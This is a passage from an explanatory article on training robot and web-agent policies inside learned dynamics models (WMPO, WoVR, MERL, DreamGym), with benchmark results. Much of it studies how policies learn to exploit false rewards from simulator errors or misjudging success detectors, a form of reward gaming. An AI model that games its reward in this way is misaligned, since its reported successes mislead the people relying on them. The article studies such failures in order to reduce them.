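5. Generate several trials from the same starting point, score them with the success detector and update the policy.

The update usually follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each trial's reward with the group's average. If two of eight trials succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the movements in the successful trials more likely. If all eight trials succeed or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from the group.

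This comparison gives rare errors a lot of weight. If seven trials fail and the eighth receives a reward by mistake, the eighth gets a score of 0.875 and the others get −0.125. The update then pushes the policy most strongly towards the wrongly rewarded trial.

### Two ways to gain a false reward

A policy can gain a false reward when the dynamics model generates an impossible event. For example, the gripper closes beside the banana, and a few frames later the banana is between its fingers. The success detector then correctly detects that the banana reaches the plate in the video. A policy can also gain a false reward when the video is accurate but the detector misclassifies it. For example, the detector might count it as a success when the gripper holds the banana just above the plate without letting go.

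Replaying the movements on the real arm distinguishes the two cases. If the dynamics model generated an impossible event, the real video shows the banana still on the table, and correcting the model takes more real trajectories. The real video looks much like the imagined one if the detector misjudged the outcome, in which case more labelled near misses are needed to correct the detector.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *WMPO*. They first trained their dynamics model on a large public collection of robot recordings, which contains mostly successes. A model trained on few failures simulates them poorly, so they trained theirs further on trials of the policy. Xu and colleagues corrected their raters' judgments in a similar way, by retraining a dynamics model on data that included failures.

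WMPO trained its success detector on real eight-frame clips. It used the last clip of each successful trial as an example of success, and earlier clips and clips from failed trials as examples of failure. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes it reports, was above 0.95 on every task.

A trial counts as successful if any of its clips passes a threshold, so the detector has many chances to be wrong. If each clip had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a failed trial with 200 clips would have an 18% chance of receiving a reward. Neighbouring clips overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but training favours movements that set off false alarms.

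The policies improved in the benchmark simulator, so the rewards can't have been mostly false. With 128 real trials per task, the average success rate on four tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1%. With 1,280 it rose to 57.6%, while GRPO applied directly to the same number of real trials reached 37.1%. The policy also learned to recover from a collision by lifting a part and realigning it, which the demonstrations did not include.

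A real robot arm had to fit a square part over a stick with 5 mm of clearance. Its success rate rose from 53% (16 of 30 trials) to 70% (21 of 30), an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### WoVR: shorter imagined trajectories and an updated model

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that the dynamics model will always make some errors and try to limit how much the policy can gain from them. For the dynamics model, they adapt a video generator with about five billion parameters. It receives the robot's movements instead of a text prompt, and the movements also adjust the network's internal signals for individual frames. The model generates eight frames per call.

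A 512-frame trial takes 64 calls to the model, so small errors can build up. To keep the scene stable, the model receives the trial's first frame and four recent frames at every call. Jiang and colleagues added noise to the recent frames during training so the model would learn to handle its own imperfect output. Removing the first frame made 512-frame videos clearly less realistic, and removing the noise had a smaller effect.

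Some imagined trials start from keyframes, which are recorded moments shortly before the policy typically fails. If the difficult moment comes at frame 400, starting there avoids 50 calls to the model. Jiang and colleagues choose one keyframe position for each task. They also ignore everything after the first reported success, because the video often becomes unreliable afterwards. This cutoff does not help if the reported success is false.

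To deal with policy shift, Jiang and colleagues pause policy training once, record new real trials with the improved policy and retrain the dynamics model on them. They then resume training in the updated model.

They tested WoVR on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The starting policy had seen one demonstration per task, and each method could use 2,500 real trajectories per group. The table shows success rates in percent:

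| Task group | Imitation only | GRPO on real trajectories | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 66.6 | 67.8 | 81.5 |
| Object | 36.3 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 82.0 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 77.5 |
| Long | 13.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Average | 39.9 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 69.2 |

WMPO did not improve on imitation in the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. WoVR improved on imitation but still failed in nearly two thirds of the long-task trials.

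Training in a learned simulator raised average success on two tasks with a real Franka arm from 61.7% to 91.7%, with 30 trials per task. Picking up a banana improved from 14 successes to 28, which is very unlikely to be chance. Picking up bread improved from 23 to 27, which could be chance. A later version of the paper covers three tasks on each of two arms. Success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on the Franka arm, but only from 15.5% to 28.9% on an AgileX Piper, a cheaper arm with less precise control.

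### Which parts of WoVR matter

The first version of the paper reports that success on the Spatial tasks fell from 81.5% to 78.2% without keyframes and to 71.0% without the model update. But a model that is never updated may also have less data, so this comparison does not show whether the new trials helped because they came from the improved policy or simply because there were more of them. The later version separates the two effects. Its results are averages over the Spatial and Object tasks:

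| Version | Real trajectories for the dynamics model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 50.0% |
| No update | 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| No update | 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| Update, no keyframes | 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 79.7% |
| Full WoVR | 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

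With the same amount of data, recording the last 1,000 trajectories with the improved policy added 5.0 points. Keyframes added 2.8 points. Most of the improvement over imitation remained without the update, so much of the benefit seems to come from practising in a reasonably good dynamics model with a working success detector.

### When imagined success runs ahead of real success

Jiang and colleagues also plotted imagined and real success rates during training on LIBERO. The gap between them measures how far the dynamics model overestimated the policy, whereas a higher real success rate shows only that training helped. Before the model was updated with new real data, imagined success could keep rising while real success lagged behind. After the update, the two rates agreed more closely. This is direct evidence of over-optimism and of the benefit of new real data.

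*WoVR+*, the follow-up by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), extends the method to three cameras and longer tasks. They ran two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 real and 120 imagined trials for each combination. Real and imagined success rates had a correlation of 0.97 across the six combinations. That is a small sample, and a high correlation does not rule out a general overestimate, as with the Hopper returns that Janner and colleagues measured.

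The dynamics model did overestimate success on a longer task of about 700 steps. A two-armed robot had to position the base of a box, put a phone in it, turn the lid over and close the box. When the model generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. In one replay, objects drifted or disappeared before the last stage. Estimates were more accurate when the model started each stage from recorded images.

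Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the policy on one stage at a time, with a separate success detector for each stage. They compared several ways of choosing the starting points, then tested each policy on the complete task:

| Imagined training | Phones packed in 20 real trials |
|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6 |
| From the beginning, reward for the whole task | 10 |
| From the beginning, reward for each stage | 11 |
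| From keyframes before the last stage | 10 |
| From the start of each stage, in proportion to how often the policy reached it | 4 |
| From the start of each stage, all equally often | 15 |

The policies in the last two rows were trained with the same dynamics model, success detectors and trajectory lengths, yet the first did worse than imitation and the second did best. The first completed the last stage in 4 of the 18 trials that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 for the second. Shortening the imagined trajectories was therefore not enough, and the policy also needed practice on the stages it seldom reached. The second policy's advantage over full-length training is less certain, because the difference between 15 and 11 successes is small for 20 trials.

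How a policy explores can also affect the quality of the imagined video. Adding separate random noise to each movement makes the arm shake, and the dynamics model predicts shaky movements poorly. Zhou and colleagues instead applied the same random shift to a whole sequence of movements. On two simulated tasks with random starting positions, this raised final success rates from 74% to 92% and from 86% to 94%. Smoother movement may also improve exploration directly, so the improvement does not measure how many false rewards the change prevented.

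Average success across six other real tasks rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, again measured over 20 trials per task. The policy practised entirely in the dynamics model, which Zhou and colleagues had trained on 120 real trials per task.

### Giving doubtful trajectories less weight

WoVR fixes the starting points and length of its imagined trajectories in advance. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) introduces MERL, which adjusts the length and influence of imagined trajectories according to the dynamics model's measured errors. In each round, MERL records new real trajectories, updates the model and replays the recorded actions in it. It then calculates an error ε from the difference between predicted and real images and the error of a network that estimates how close the robot is to success. The image difference can detect impossible events, and the network's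 error can detect misjudged progress.

MERL smooths ε over successive rounds and converts it into a trust score

χ = 1 / [1 + (ε/ε_ref)^κ],

where ε_ref is a reference error and κ sets how sharply trust falls. The share of the policy update that comes from imagined data is 0.05 + 0.90χ, and imagined trajectories run for 8 + 24χ steps, rounded down. When the error equals the reference, χ is 0.5, so half of the update comes from imagined trajectories of 20 steps. If κ is 2 and the error doubles, χ falls to 0.2. The imagined share is then 23% and the length 12 steps.

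Each piece of a trajectory also gets a trust score. Pieces with a smaller estimated error are more likely to be used in training and have more influence on it. A separate network estimates the error, because new imagined behaviour has no real video to compare with. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the real errors, falling to 0.64 for the later parts of imagined trajectories. The network is trained on recorded trajectories, so it may miss errors in situations that the policy has reached only in imagined ones, as prediction sets can after a policy change.

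The tests used LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changes such as different object positions. The second column of figures averages the success rate over the whole of training, so it also rewards fast learning:

| Training | Final success | Average success during training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.2% | not applicable |
| Real trajectories only | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| With imagined data, fixed model | 73.3% | 59.8% |
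| With imagined data, fixed model and trust | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| With imagined data, updated model | 76.2% | 65.4% |
| With imagined data, updated model and trust (MERL) | 79.7% | 70.6% |

Adding imagined data from a fixed model made the policy worse than training on real trajectories alone. Updating the model or using trust reduced the harm, but only using both made the policy better than training without imagined data, by 2.5 points.

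To test the trust scores more directly, the researchers trained policies on equal numbers of imagined pieces with high, middle and low trust. Average success during training was 69.9%, 68.3% and 66.7%, respectively. The 3.2-point difference between high and low trust is probably real (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.4, over three training runs), but the least trusted third of the imagined data was still nearly as useful as the most trusted. Because these figures are averages over training, they are weak evidence about final success.

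Trials on a real arm used 50 demonstrations for each of two tasks, with no further real data for training. Each policy had 20 attempts per task:

| Training | Block into box | Lid onto pot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 8 | 6 | 14 of 40 |
| Reinforcement learning without imagined data | 12 | 10 | 22 of 40 |
| Imagined data, updated model | 13 | 11 | 24 of 40 |
| Trust based on images only | 16 | 15 | 31 of 40 |
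| Full MERL | 17 | 15 | 32 of 40 |

The 95% confidence intervals are 65% to 90% for full MERL and 45% to 74% for the version without trust, so trust probably helps on the real arm, but this is uncertain. Adding the progress error to the trust score produced one more success in 40 trials, which is too small a difference to be evidence that it helps.

### How much the imagined data add

Jiang and colleagues found that WoVR beat GRPO on real trajectories by almost 25 points. In *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination*, WoVR reached 77.8% on LIBERO-PRO and WMPO reached 75.4%, compared with 77.1% for SimpleVLA-RL, which uses no dynamics model. The researchers had to adapt WoVR and WMPO to LIBERO-PRO and may not have found the best settings.

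Much of the discrepancy probably comes from differences in how well reinforcement learning worked without imagined data. In the WoVR study, GRPO needed nearly a thousand new trajectories for each update, so 2,500 trajectories allowed very few updates. On LIBERO-PRO, policies learned from only six new trajectories per round. WoVR's large advantage over GRPO therefore does not show that imagined data would add much to a more efficient method.

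Real data can also account for much of the improvement reported for a whole method. In *VLAW*, real trials improve the dynamics model, and generated trials supplement the policy's training data. The real-robot success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and training on the generated trials accounted for 11.6 of them.

Zhou and colleagues used a simpler method, training the policy to imitate real successes and the imagined trials that the detector counted as successful. On a simulated bell-pressing task, the success rate rose from 71% to 91% when starting positions came from a fixed set, but only from 73% to 77% when they were random. The imagined successes mainly helped in situations close to those the policy had already practised.

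### Software agents trained on generated experience

Agents that use websites and other software can also train on imagined trajectories. The dynamics model is then a language model that takes a description of the current page and the agent's action, such as a click, and writes a description of the next page. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced DreamGym, which works this way. Its language model reasons step by step before predicting the next state and reward, and retrieves similar recorded trajectories to keep its predictions consistent with the real environment.

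Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents in the actual benchmark environments, including a simulated shop and a set of working websites. Where ordinary reinforcement learning was practical, agents trained only on generated experience performed about as well as agents trained in the environment itself. This success means that most of what they learned from generated experience cannot have been false, but it does not show how far the generated rewards exceeded the real ones.

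In DreamGym, the same language model predicts both the next state and the reward, so the two kinds of false reward can occur together. If the model wrongly predicts that an order will go through without a delivery address, it may generate a confirmation page and then reward the agent for completing the purchase. A separate success detector given only the confirmation page would also count the purchase as complete. Submitting the order in the real shop would reveal the error.
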